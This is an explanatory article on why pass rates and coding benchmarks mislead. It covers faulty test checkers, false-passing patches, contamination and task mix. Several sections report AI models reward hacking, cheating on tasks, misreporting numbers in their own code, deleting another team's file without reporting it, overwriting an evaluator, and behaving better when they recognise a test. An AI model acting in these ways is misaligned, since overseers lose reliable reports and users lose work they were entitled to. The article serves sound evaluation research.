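If a checker accepts wrong code and rejects correct code at the same rate p, its errors multiply the training signal by 1 − 2p on average. This factor is the checker's Youden's J. With p at 20%, the signal is on average 60% as strong as it would be without errors, but it still points in the right direction.

Late in training, Qwen3 8B's average score was within one point of its score when trained without errors at every error rate tested up to 20%, and two points lower at 30%. It dropped much further at 40%. These figures are imprecise because the validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. Errors that affected individual answers instead of whole groups seemed to do more harm, though there were only two training runs per setting.

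Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model met a problem, and they note that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that do persist. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with an exact checker, and then made the checker accept certain wrong answers. The table gives each model's accuracy on new problems after training:

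| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the models learned to open with the word and then do the sum, mostly correctly. Once nearly every answer passed, they had little left to learn from, and accuracy stalled. With "python", they learned to write what looked like code and make up its output, so they lost the arithmetic skill they had started with.

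A trigger did the most damage when the model already used it often and answers containing it tended to be wrong. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" and trained normally against the same faulty checker. The average error rate at the start of training did not predict these results.

How consistently the checker made the error also mattered. When it accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the error, and training went almost as well as with the exact checker. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

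These experiments are an extreme case because a model that learns the keyword on one problem can use it on every other. Starting a maximum at zero gets wrong code past the tests for one task but doesn't help with sorting dates. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi distinguish persistent errors that a model can learn to trigger, which tend to make training stall or collapse, from those it can't turn into a general method, which tend to reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. The damage from a real test suite therefore depends on which kind of gap it has.

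### How often wrong patches pass

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the report and the project's code, and writes a patch (a change to the code). The patch passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the developers' fix and doesn't break existing tests.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches for 49 of these tasks and ran the projects' tests on them. On 14 tasks, at least one patch passed. The model succeeded on its first attempt at nine of these, and on the other five only after retrying with the logs of its failed attempts. The test runs confirm that the patches pass, but the claim that they are wrong relies on the model having written incorrect code as asked. In a smaller audit of R2E-Gym, a collection of training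 tasks, wrong patches passed on 4 of 16.

An attacker who tries to fool the tests may succeed where ordinary coding systems would not. Rajan therefore compared the scores of 134 systems submitted to the benchmark on the 14 weak tasks and on the other 35. Among tasks that human developers rated as similarly difficult, the systems scored 14.14 points higher on the weak ones, with a 95% interval from 11.80 to 16.48.

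That interval is much too narrow because Rajan pooled the 134 differences as if each came from a separate study, when every system attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 weak tasks are easier for some other reason, they are easier for all the systems, so adding more systems does not remove the error.

The published figures show roughly how much this matters. An interval of that width implies a standard error of about 1.2 points. If it came from 134 independent estimates of similar precision, each would have a standard error of about 14 points, which is plausible when comparing one system's results on 14 tasks with its results on 35. If the systems' errors were perfectly correlated, pooling would not reduce the uncertainty, and the interval would run from about −13 to +41. The true uncertainty lies somewhere between these extremes. That 123 of the 134 differences were positive is also weaker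 evidence than it looks, since shared tasks would produce agreement anyway.

The tasks also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, astropy and django. Tasks from the same project share developers and testing habits, so the effective sample is even smaller. The other ten projects may have better or worse tests.

Difficulty may also explain part of the gap, because a small, simple fix is easier to write and may come with fewer tests. Without the difficulty bands, the gap was 25.64 points, so the bands removed almost half of it, and finer ratings might remove more. The comparison makes it plausible that weak tests inflate scores, but it can't show by how much, because Rajan did not check whether the systems' passing patches were correct.

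*UTBoost* (2025) reran passing patches against additional tests and found that 15.7% (92 of 584) were wrong on SWE-bench Verified and 28.4% were wrong on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two more audits. In one, researchers read 251 patches from a single system and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. In the other, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong.

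These figures vary because the audits used different systems, tasks and definitions of "wrong", but all are large enough to matter. If an agent scores 60% and 15.7% of its passes are false, it solved about 51% of the tasks, not counting any correct patches that the tests rejected.

### Training with leaky and hardened tests

Audits of finished patches can't show what happens when a model trains against weak tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a preregistered experiment to find out. Two groups of training runs used the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, the same 250 MBPP tasks and the same settings. Each group had five runs of 400 steps. The only difference was the tests that decided the reward:

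- The leaky group used the original MBPP tests, about three per task.
- The hardened group used the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task, in place of the originals.

Zhang then gave both groups 292 tasks that they had not trained on and graded all the answers with the extra tests.

The leaky group earned 8.37 points more reward during training, so anyone comparing training pass rates would have thought the leaky runs had gone better. On the held-out tasks, the hardened group was ahead by 0.20 points, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points behind to 0.74 ahead. Before the experiment, Zhang had set 1.5 points as the margin for a meaningful loss, and the result was well inside it. Both groups improved on the original model by about two to three points on held-out MBPP tasks, so the small gap does not mean training failed in both.

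The extra tests are also sometimes wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 answers that had earned a reward in the leaky group but failed the extra tests, using written rules that a person had approved task by task. Only 47.57% were confirmed as wrong code. In the rest, the extra tests had rejected correct programs, used inputs that the task did not allow, required a convention that the task did not specify, or run out of time or memory. The confirmed share was 68.84% at first and fell as Zhang found more of these faults. The 95% interval for the 47.57% figure is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the failures cluster on a few tasks.

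About 15% of the rewarded answers failed the extra tests, and roughly 7% of all rewarded answers were confirmed as wrong. Many of the apparent false passes were disagreements between two imperfect test suites, but a good deal of broken code still passed the original tests and earned a reward.

### Errors the model already made

If the model had learned to exploit the leaky tests, the share of its rewarded answers that failed the extra tests should have grown. That share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

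Zhang had also predicted where the false passes would occur. Before training, the original model wrote 16 answers to each task, and Zhang calculated the task's leakiness, which is the share of answers passing the original tests that failed the extra ones. If ten answers pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4. Leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with each task's share of false passes during training. On tasks that the audit had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others.

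The models were already making the same mistakes before training. Zhang looked at 11 errors that kept earning rewards and sampled new answers from three untrained models. For nine of these errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained models'. The trained models also didn't just repeat one wrong program. For the error that earned the most rewards, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

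Zhang concludes that the leaky tests selected errors the model already made, and that training did not teach the model to exploit the tests. Group-based training partly explains this. When a group contains both a correct program and a false pass, both get the same advantage, so the update does not favor the false pass over the correct program. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing answer, every pass was false, and all the positive advantage went to answers that failed the extra tests. The model therefore had an opportunity to learn to exploit the tests. Exploitation did not grow in these runs, but the algorithm does not guarantee that result.

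Selection can raise a pass rate even when the assistant gets no training and so neither improves nor learns anything about the tests. Suppose that on one hard task, 1% of the programs an assistant writes are correct, 4% are wrong but pass, and 95% fail. With one attempt, it passes 5% of the time. If it can retry until a program passes, up to 50 attempts, it passes 92% of the time, but four out of five accepted programs are still wrong.

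A growing share of false passes can hide a fall in quality, as in the earlier example where the pass rate rose from 64% to 80%. But suppose 15% of passes are false throughout, and the pass rate rises from 50% to 60%. The share of tasks really solved then rises from 42.5% to 51%, so most of the improvement is real, even though both scores are too high. Weak tests that stay the same can account for most of a rise only if false passes become more common.

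### Larger models, longer tasks and shared gaps

Zhang's result holds for small models, short functions and short training runs. The experiment could not reliably detect a held-out loss of about 0.2 to 1.5 points. It also left open whether performance suffered on the held-out tasks with leaky tests, where the hardened group did 1.60 points better with the Qwen model but 1.39 points worse when Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model.

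Zhang tested whether 400 steps was too short by running 800-step versions with the DeepSeek model and a Llama model, three runs per group. Neither model showed growth in the share of groups where every pass was false. The DeepSeek runs had a good chance of detecting a rise of about half a point per 100 steps, or four points over the whole run. The Llama runs would probably have missed a rise of that size. All these runs used the same 250 tasks, so they can't show whether other tasks would have given the models more to exploit.

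Zhang, Xu and colleagues provide evidence from a larger model and more realistic work. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks similar to SWE-bench. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script demonstrated the fault. By this rule, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong. The true figure could be higher, because another 37.3% were undetermined. But some of the confirmed cases may be mistaken. When two of the researchers checked 15 of them, one agreed that the code was wrong in 10 cases and the other in 12.

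They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 of these tasks, with and without new tests that caught about a quarter of the false passes. The new tests lowered the training reward by 13 points on the tasks that had them. But regrading patches from the model trained without the new tests lowered its reward by about as much, so that model had not learned to make noticeably more of the errors they catch. Adding the tests did not detectably change scores on held-out tasks either. This matches Zhang's finding, although about three-quarters of the known false passes remained in both versions of the training.

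Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, reached a different conclusion about held-out performance. They found that the tests for 5,351 of 17,861 training tasks would give full reward to a plausible wrong patch. Strengthening the tests lowered their 4-billion-parameter model's scores on training tasks but raised its scores on held-out ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out that these gains come from single runs, so chance may explain some of the difference. The two teams also strengthened different tasks and used different training methods. The teams agree that weak tests inflate training scores, but disagree on how much weak tests limit what the model learns.

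Exploitation can grow quickly when many tasks share the same gap, as with the model judges that accepted padded or superficial answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of logic puzzles in which models had to find a rule that explained some labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the labels were correct, so the models learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule. The checker's score and the true score diverged from about step 250. In another experiment, a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end, it was cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. Both tricks work on any task with the same kind of checker.

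## When benchmarks saturate, leak or are recognised

AI companies also publish pass rates on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks for comparing models. The coding company might use these scores to choose a model for its assistant. Weak tests can inflate the scores, and benchmarks also become less informative as they age.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models come so close to the highest attainable score that their results no longer show which of them is better. It is contaminated when its tasks or solutions are in a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. On a coding benchmark, a correct patch should pass even if the model remembers it, but the pass is then poor evidence that the model could fix a new bug, which is what people want to learn from the score.

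### How broken tasks limit an honest score

The highest attainable score is often below 100%. Suppose 15 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have tests that require something the task description never mentions, such as a particular function name. A perfect programmer would pass the other 85 and might guess one or two of the missing requirements. If models' scores level off at 83%, the cause may be these tests rather than a limit in the models' ability.

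A model that scores 92% must have passed at least 7 of the 15 broken tasks, whose descriptions leave out something it needed to know. It may well have seen the solutions. It could also have guessed the names from the project's conventions, or the reviewers who called the tasks impossible could have been wrong. A few such passes therefore prove little, but a large number is strong evidence of leaked answers.

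### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen from 1,699 in the original SWE-bench that software engineers had reviewed. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

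The audit covered the 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Those 82 make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but the true share of flawed tasks could be higher because nobody audited the other 362.

In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. In one, from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One of these, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes a single fault, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven had other problems.

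If no model could honestly pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best models were already close to that. But GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If those 31 were among the 82 and a good guess had a one-in-five chance of passing each flawed task, a model would pass only about 16 of the 82. Either GPT-5.2 had information from outside the tasks, or many of the tasks were easier than the reviewers thought.

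The tests for one task from Django, a web framework, needed a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter in about version 4.1. Django's public release notes mention it, so the model could have learned this without seeing the benchmark. Removing benchmark files from the training data would not have kept the model from learning it.

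To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the developers' fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a fix when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have given them away, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. The audit gives examples of recall but doesn't count the affected tasks, so it can't show how many points of any model's score came from memory.

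The way OpenAI chose tasks also affected which flaws its audit could find. The audit skipped tasks that o3 passed consistently, and o3 was more likely to do so when a task's tests accepted wrong patches. This is probably why the audit found mostly flaws that lower scores, while the audits that reran passing patches found wrong patches that had raised scores.

Changes in how people run a benchmark can raise scores too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026, a research group that runs the benchmark itself upgraded the software that connects models to the tasks and let models use more text. When the group retested key models, their scores improved significantly, although neither the models nor the tasks had changed.

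Companies also leave out tasks that do not run reliably on their computers, and the omitted tasks differ between companies. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch calculates that leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects the real effect to be far smaller. But a comparison of two close scores should use the same tasks and setup.

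### A replacement with similar faults

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from Pro. On Pro's 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of this second benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken, and two separate reviews examined those. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. The percentages from the two benchmarks are easy to confuse because some are shares of the tasks reviewed and others are shares of the whole benchmark:

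| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, agent review | SWE-bench Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 | 286 |
| Tasks judged broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Share of tasks reviewed | 59.4% | 69.9% | 87.1% |
| Share of the benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. "Broken" covers faults with opposite effects on the pass rate, so the figure does not mean that 30% of passes were false. Tests that are too strict and task descriptions that omit requirements or mislead the model cause good work to fail, which lowers the checker's sensitivity and the pass rate. Tests that check too little let incomplete work pass, which lowers specificity and raises the pass rate.

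The engineers judged weak coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69, while the agent review judged it to be the main fault in 4.1%, or about 30. If the other broken tasks were all impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be about 75% by the engineers' labels and 77% by the agents'. The best score, 80.3%, is above both limits. Leading models must therefore have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that the reviewers thought were unfair, depending on whose labels are used.

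That excess could come from leaked solutions, but models can sometimes work out an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. Some of the labels may also be wrong. The reviewers disagreed about many tasks, and a misleading description makes a task harder but not always impossible.

The known faults cannot explain most of the rise, though. A score of 80.3% means that 587 tasks passed. Even if those included all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken, at least 338 of the other 482 also passed, or 70%. The earlier score of 23.3% means that 170 tasks passed, so at most 35% of those 482 did. The pass rate on tasks with no known fault therefore at least roughly doubled in eight months.

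This shows that a benchmark can have many broken tasks and still register a large change. It doesn't prove that the models became twice as good at programming, because the 482 tasks may include undetected weak tests and later models may have seen more of the solutions. Broken tasks matter most when scores are near the limit, where a three-point difference between two models could come entirely from how each handles unfair tasks.

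### When saturation reflects real progress

Models can also saturate a benchmark by becoming good at what it measures. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

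A score that close to 100% makes one kind of fault unlikely. If many problems had wrong answer keys, a model that solved them correctly would have failed them. The score can't rule out leaked answers, because a model that had memorised the whole key would also do very well. Telling real progress from leaked answers takes other evidence:

- New problems of similar difficulty, written after the model's training ended, should be about as easy for a model that has learned the skill. A model that relied on memory should do much worse.
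- The model's working should lead to its answer, and the answer should change correctly when someone changes the details of the problem.
- If nobody had solved a problem before, its solution can't have leaked.

A single set of results can reflect both recall of training data and real progress. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks of repairing real software vulnerabilities. Clauday's *Endor Labs Tested Fable 5 on Real Security Work* reports that the company confirmed cheating on 38 of them, nearly always because the model reproduced a fix it had seen in training. But the model also solved four tasks that no earlier combination of model and agent software had solved, and the company's checks suggested these solutions were genuine.

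Answers can leak during a test as well as before it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited the records of 22 models on tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were not counted. Some models had looked up published solutions online. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic had called Cybench saturated for one of its models without reporting a check for cheating. That model may have solved the tasks without cheating, but a near-perfect pass rate alone could not show that it did.

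### Falling rates of cheating

Some benchmarks measure whether a model behaves well, so a pass means that the model did not cheat, deceive its user or otherwise misbehave. Recent results look encouraging. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Two new Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

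According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and did not report it. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. At the high end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a cheating rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

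These figures compare 20 models with one another and do not follow one company's models over time. The newer Google models did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they may differ from it in size and purpose as well as age. Other tests cannot easily show the change over time either. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a British government study in July 2026 tried to cheat, but that study used cybersecurity tasks, which may offer more opportunities to do so.

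An average can hide a problem in one area, as with Li's pooled tests. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have an average cheating rate of only 4%.

A measured cheating rate can also be low because the checker misses some of the cheating. The British study used a language model to look for cheating in the records, and its publisher, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known shortcuts into a benchmark's tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one, without relying on a model judge or a human reviewer.

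peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes nearly overlooking some cheating. The automated graders had marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected a bug in the graders. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, and that the difference was large enough to change what the solutions did.

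### Models that recognise a test

Even with a perfect checker, the result may not represent ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when an added opening sentence in the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% without it and 53% with it).

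Suppose a model cheats in 34% of runs when it does not recognise a test and in 7% when it does. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, its measured cheating rate is

0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 34% = 28.6%

If a later version recognises four-fifths of them as tests, the measured rate falls by more than half, to 12.4%. The model still cheats just as often as before on work it doesn't think is a test.

This only illustrates how recognition could lower a score. The real experiment covered one artificial environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The 34% is not the model's cheating rate in ordinary use. The added sentence may also have worked as a warning. Kouremetis found that telling models not to cheat and stating explicit penalties reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, so a prompt can deter cheating whether or not the model suspects a test.

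Fable 5.2 probably did improve in some ways. It cheated less than Fable 5.1 in this environment even without the sentence, and about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on a wider set of tests. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, it exploited the flaws. Its low rate on tasks built to catch cheating may be a poor predictor of how often it cheats when the opportunity is accidental.

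Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. The correct purpose and a wrong one moved the results in opposite directions.

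The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. A model might, for instance, mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and continue despite a warning. Recognising a test can therefore lower a model's score as well as raise it, depending on what the model thinks the test rewards. This may also reconcile the two experiments' results, because peralice added a sentence saying that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to stating its purpose.

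### Good behaviour and the wish to score well

Training may make models more sensitive to what a test rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic checker that scores the model in training or testing. As long as the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a reward-seeking one behave the same way, so a good score on an honesty test cannot distinguish them.

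The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. For the other, the researchers swapped the two preferences. They did not use the simpler method of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may treat that as a test too. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and chose the option that users wanted.

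Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. If a model follows its developers' wishes, it should break the promise less often when the leadership prefers honesty. If it follows the grader, the pattern should reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

gap = promise-breaking when the grader rewards completion − promise-breaking when the grader rewards honesty

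Højmark and colleagues applied this to two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), one early and one late, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points.

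The researchers found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the grader disagreed with users or OpenAI's leadership, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the conflict did not involve the grader, its choices changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to any preference it had read about.

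The invented documents are the main source of uncertainty. Højmark and colleagues matched the two sets in length, tone and variety, but could not rule out other differences that favoured one side. On the early checkpoint, both sets reduced promise-breaking below its original rate, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The checkpoints also came from an older model without the safety training given to released products, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

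The late checkpoint would look fairly honest in a test that it believed rewarded honesty. It broke its promise only 9% of the time under that belief, but in most runs when it believed the opposite. A very low cheating rate on Gray Swan's test could therefore come from an honest model or from one that behaves honestly mainly when it believes honesty is rewarded. The tracker keeps its tasks private, which guards against memorised answers, but a model can recognise a task as a test without having seen it before.

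Models' recognition that they are being tested also seems to be influencing more of their choices in tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that it has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether models act as their developers intend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal states to look for signs that it thought it was in a test and that this had influenced a choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of the test transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

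That percentage does not show whether the choices became better or worse. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect, which readers would need to correct the safety results. If a model noticed every test but behaved the same way regardless, its noticing would not distort the results.

Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how an unreleased model would respond. The conversations came from users of an earlier model, so they contain fewer signs of an artificial test. After a release, a company can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real situations, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track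 that difference directly.

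## When the input mix changes

The coding company's pass rate also depends on how many of its requests are easy. Suppose half of the requests are easy and half are hard. The assistant answers 80% of the easy ones well and 40% of the hard ones, and the judge has its original sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.90. By the pass-rate identity, easy requests pass 78% of the time and hard ones 44%. If 70% of the next month's requests are easy, the overall rate rises by 6.8 points:

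| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Overall, 50% easy | Overall, 70% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 80% | 40% | 60% | 68% |
| Pass rate | 78% | 44% | 61% | 67.8% |

The pass rate rises because a larger share of users get good answers, but the assistant is no better at either kind of request. A developer who credits the rise to a new prompt is mistaken, and the rise will disappear if the hard requests come back.

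### The same models on different tasks

METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own, has documented how much a result can depend on the choice of tasks. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, so the ratio between them rose from about 16 to about 59. For models released since 2023, the estimated time for the horizon to double fell from 165 to 131 days. METR calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

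The task mix doesn't explain all of this. Results vary from run to run, and most of the new estimates were within the wide intervals around the old ones. METR also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to reward-hack, so the checker changed too. The new evaluation software probably had little effect, because three models did about equally well on the new tasks with the old software and the new.

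Removing bad tasks can also change a score substantially. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of its 500 tasks, double its score on the original benchmark. The new score may well have been fairer, since reviewers had screened out faulty tasks, but none of the increase came from a better model. OpenAI also published difficulty labels, which let people compare scores on tasks of similar difficulty. Only 45 of the 500 tasks were in the hardest group, so a model that went from solving none of them to all of them would gain just nine points overall.

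Inputs can change even when the type of task stays the same. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) sorted benchmark questions by date and tested fixed models on each year's questions. Two versions of GPT-5.6 scored higher on questions about later news articles but lower on predicting which papers later scientific articles would cite. Across 19 open-source models and 12 datasets, the most recent year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than an average of all earlier years. Some pairs of models also swapped ranks from one period to another. An old benchmark average can therefore be a poor baseline for this month's pass rate, even if the model has not changed.

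### Tasks and failures that go uncounted

If users learn that the assistant is bad at moving databases, they may stop asking it to. Those failures then stop appearing in the company's records, and the pass rate rises.

METR (2026) had a related problem in an experiment testing whether AI tools speed up programmers. Developers submitted tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so the experiment probably underestimated the speed-up. For the coding company, the missing tasks would be those the assistant does badly, so the bias would make the assistant look better. No one could have detected either bias from the records of submitted tasks, and METR learned of its own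 by asking developers. It is considering giving developers fixed tasks, among other alternatives.

A product can also raise its rate by withholding weak outputs. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests code as a programmer types. In a simplified version of their training method, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance a of being accepted, its average reward is

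0.75a − 0.25(1 − a) = a − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now accept about 303 of 790. Programmers benefit from having far fewer bad suggestions to reject (487 instead of 700). But the number of accepted suggestions hardly changes, so the higher rate could come almost entirely from better decisions about when to suggest something.

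Reporting the number of accepted suggestions alongside the rate would reveal this, though counts can mislead too. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also tracks how often Copilot shows a suggestion and how much accepted text stays in the code.

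Some failures drop out of the calculation by accident. If 50 of 1,000 requests end in a crash and the company stops counting them, 610 passes give a pass rate of 64.2% instead of 61%. The set of tasks behind a benchmark score can also differ, even between one company's models. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic used 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but all 500 for later releases.

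### More attempts at each task

The company might let the assistant try again whenever the judge rejects an answer, and count the request as a pass if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently passes with probability r, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

1 − (1 − r)^k

With two attempts, the pass rate rises from 78% to 95% on easy requests and from 44% to 69% on hard ones. If half the requests are easy and half are hard, the overall pass rate rises from 61% to 82%, although each attempt is no better than before.

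Retries can still help users if the judge also runs in the live product. In this example, the share of requests that end with a good answer the judge accepts rises from 57% to 76%. The share that end with a false pass rises too, from 4% to about 6%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the assistant always solves 44% of the hard tasks and never solves the rest, a second attempt adds nothing. The formula therefore tends to overstate the benefit of a second attempt, and the company can't use it to convert a two-attempt score into a one-attempt score. The company should compare versions with the same number of attempts and the same time limit, since an agent with more time may test and revise its work before submitting it.

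### Reweighting to a fixed mix

Demographers face a similar problem when they compare death rates. A town with many old people will have a higher death rate than a younger one, even if people of the same age are equally healthy in both. Direct standardisation solves this by applying each town's death rates by age to the same standard population.

For the coding company, the standardised pass rate is

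Σ wₖ × pₖ

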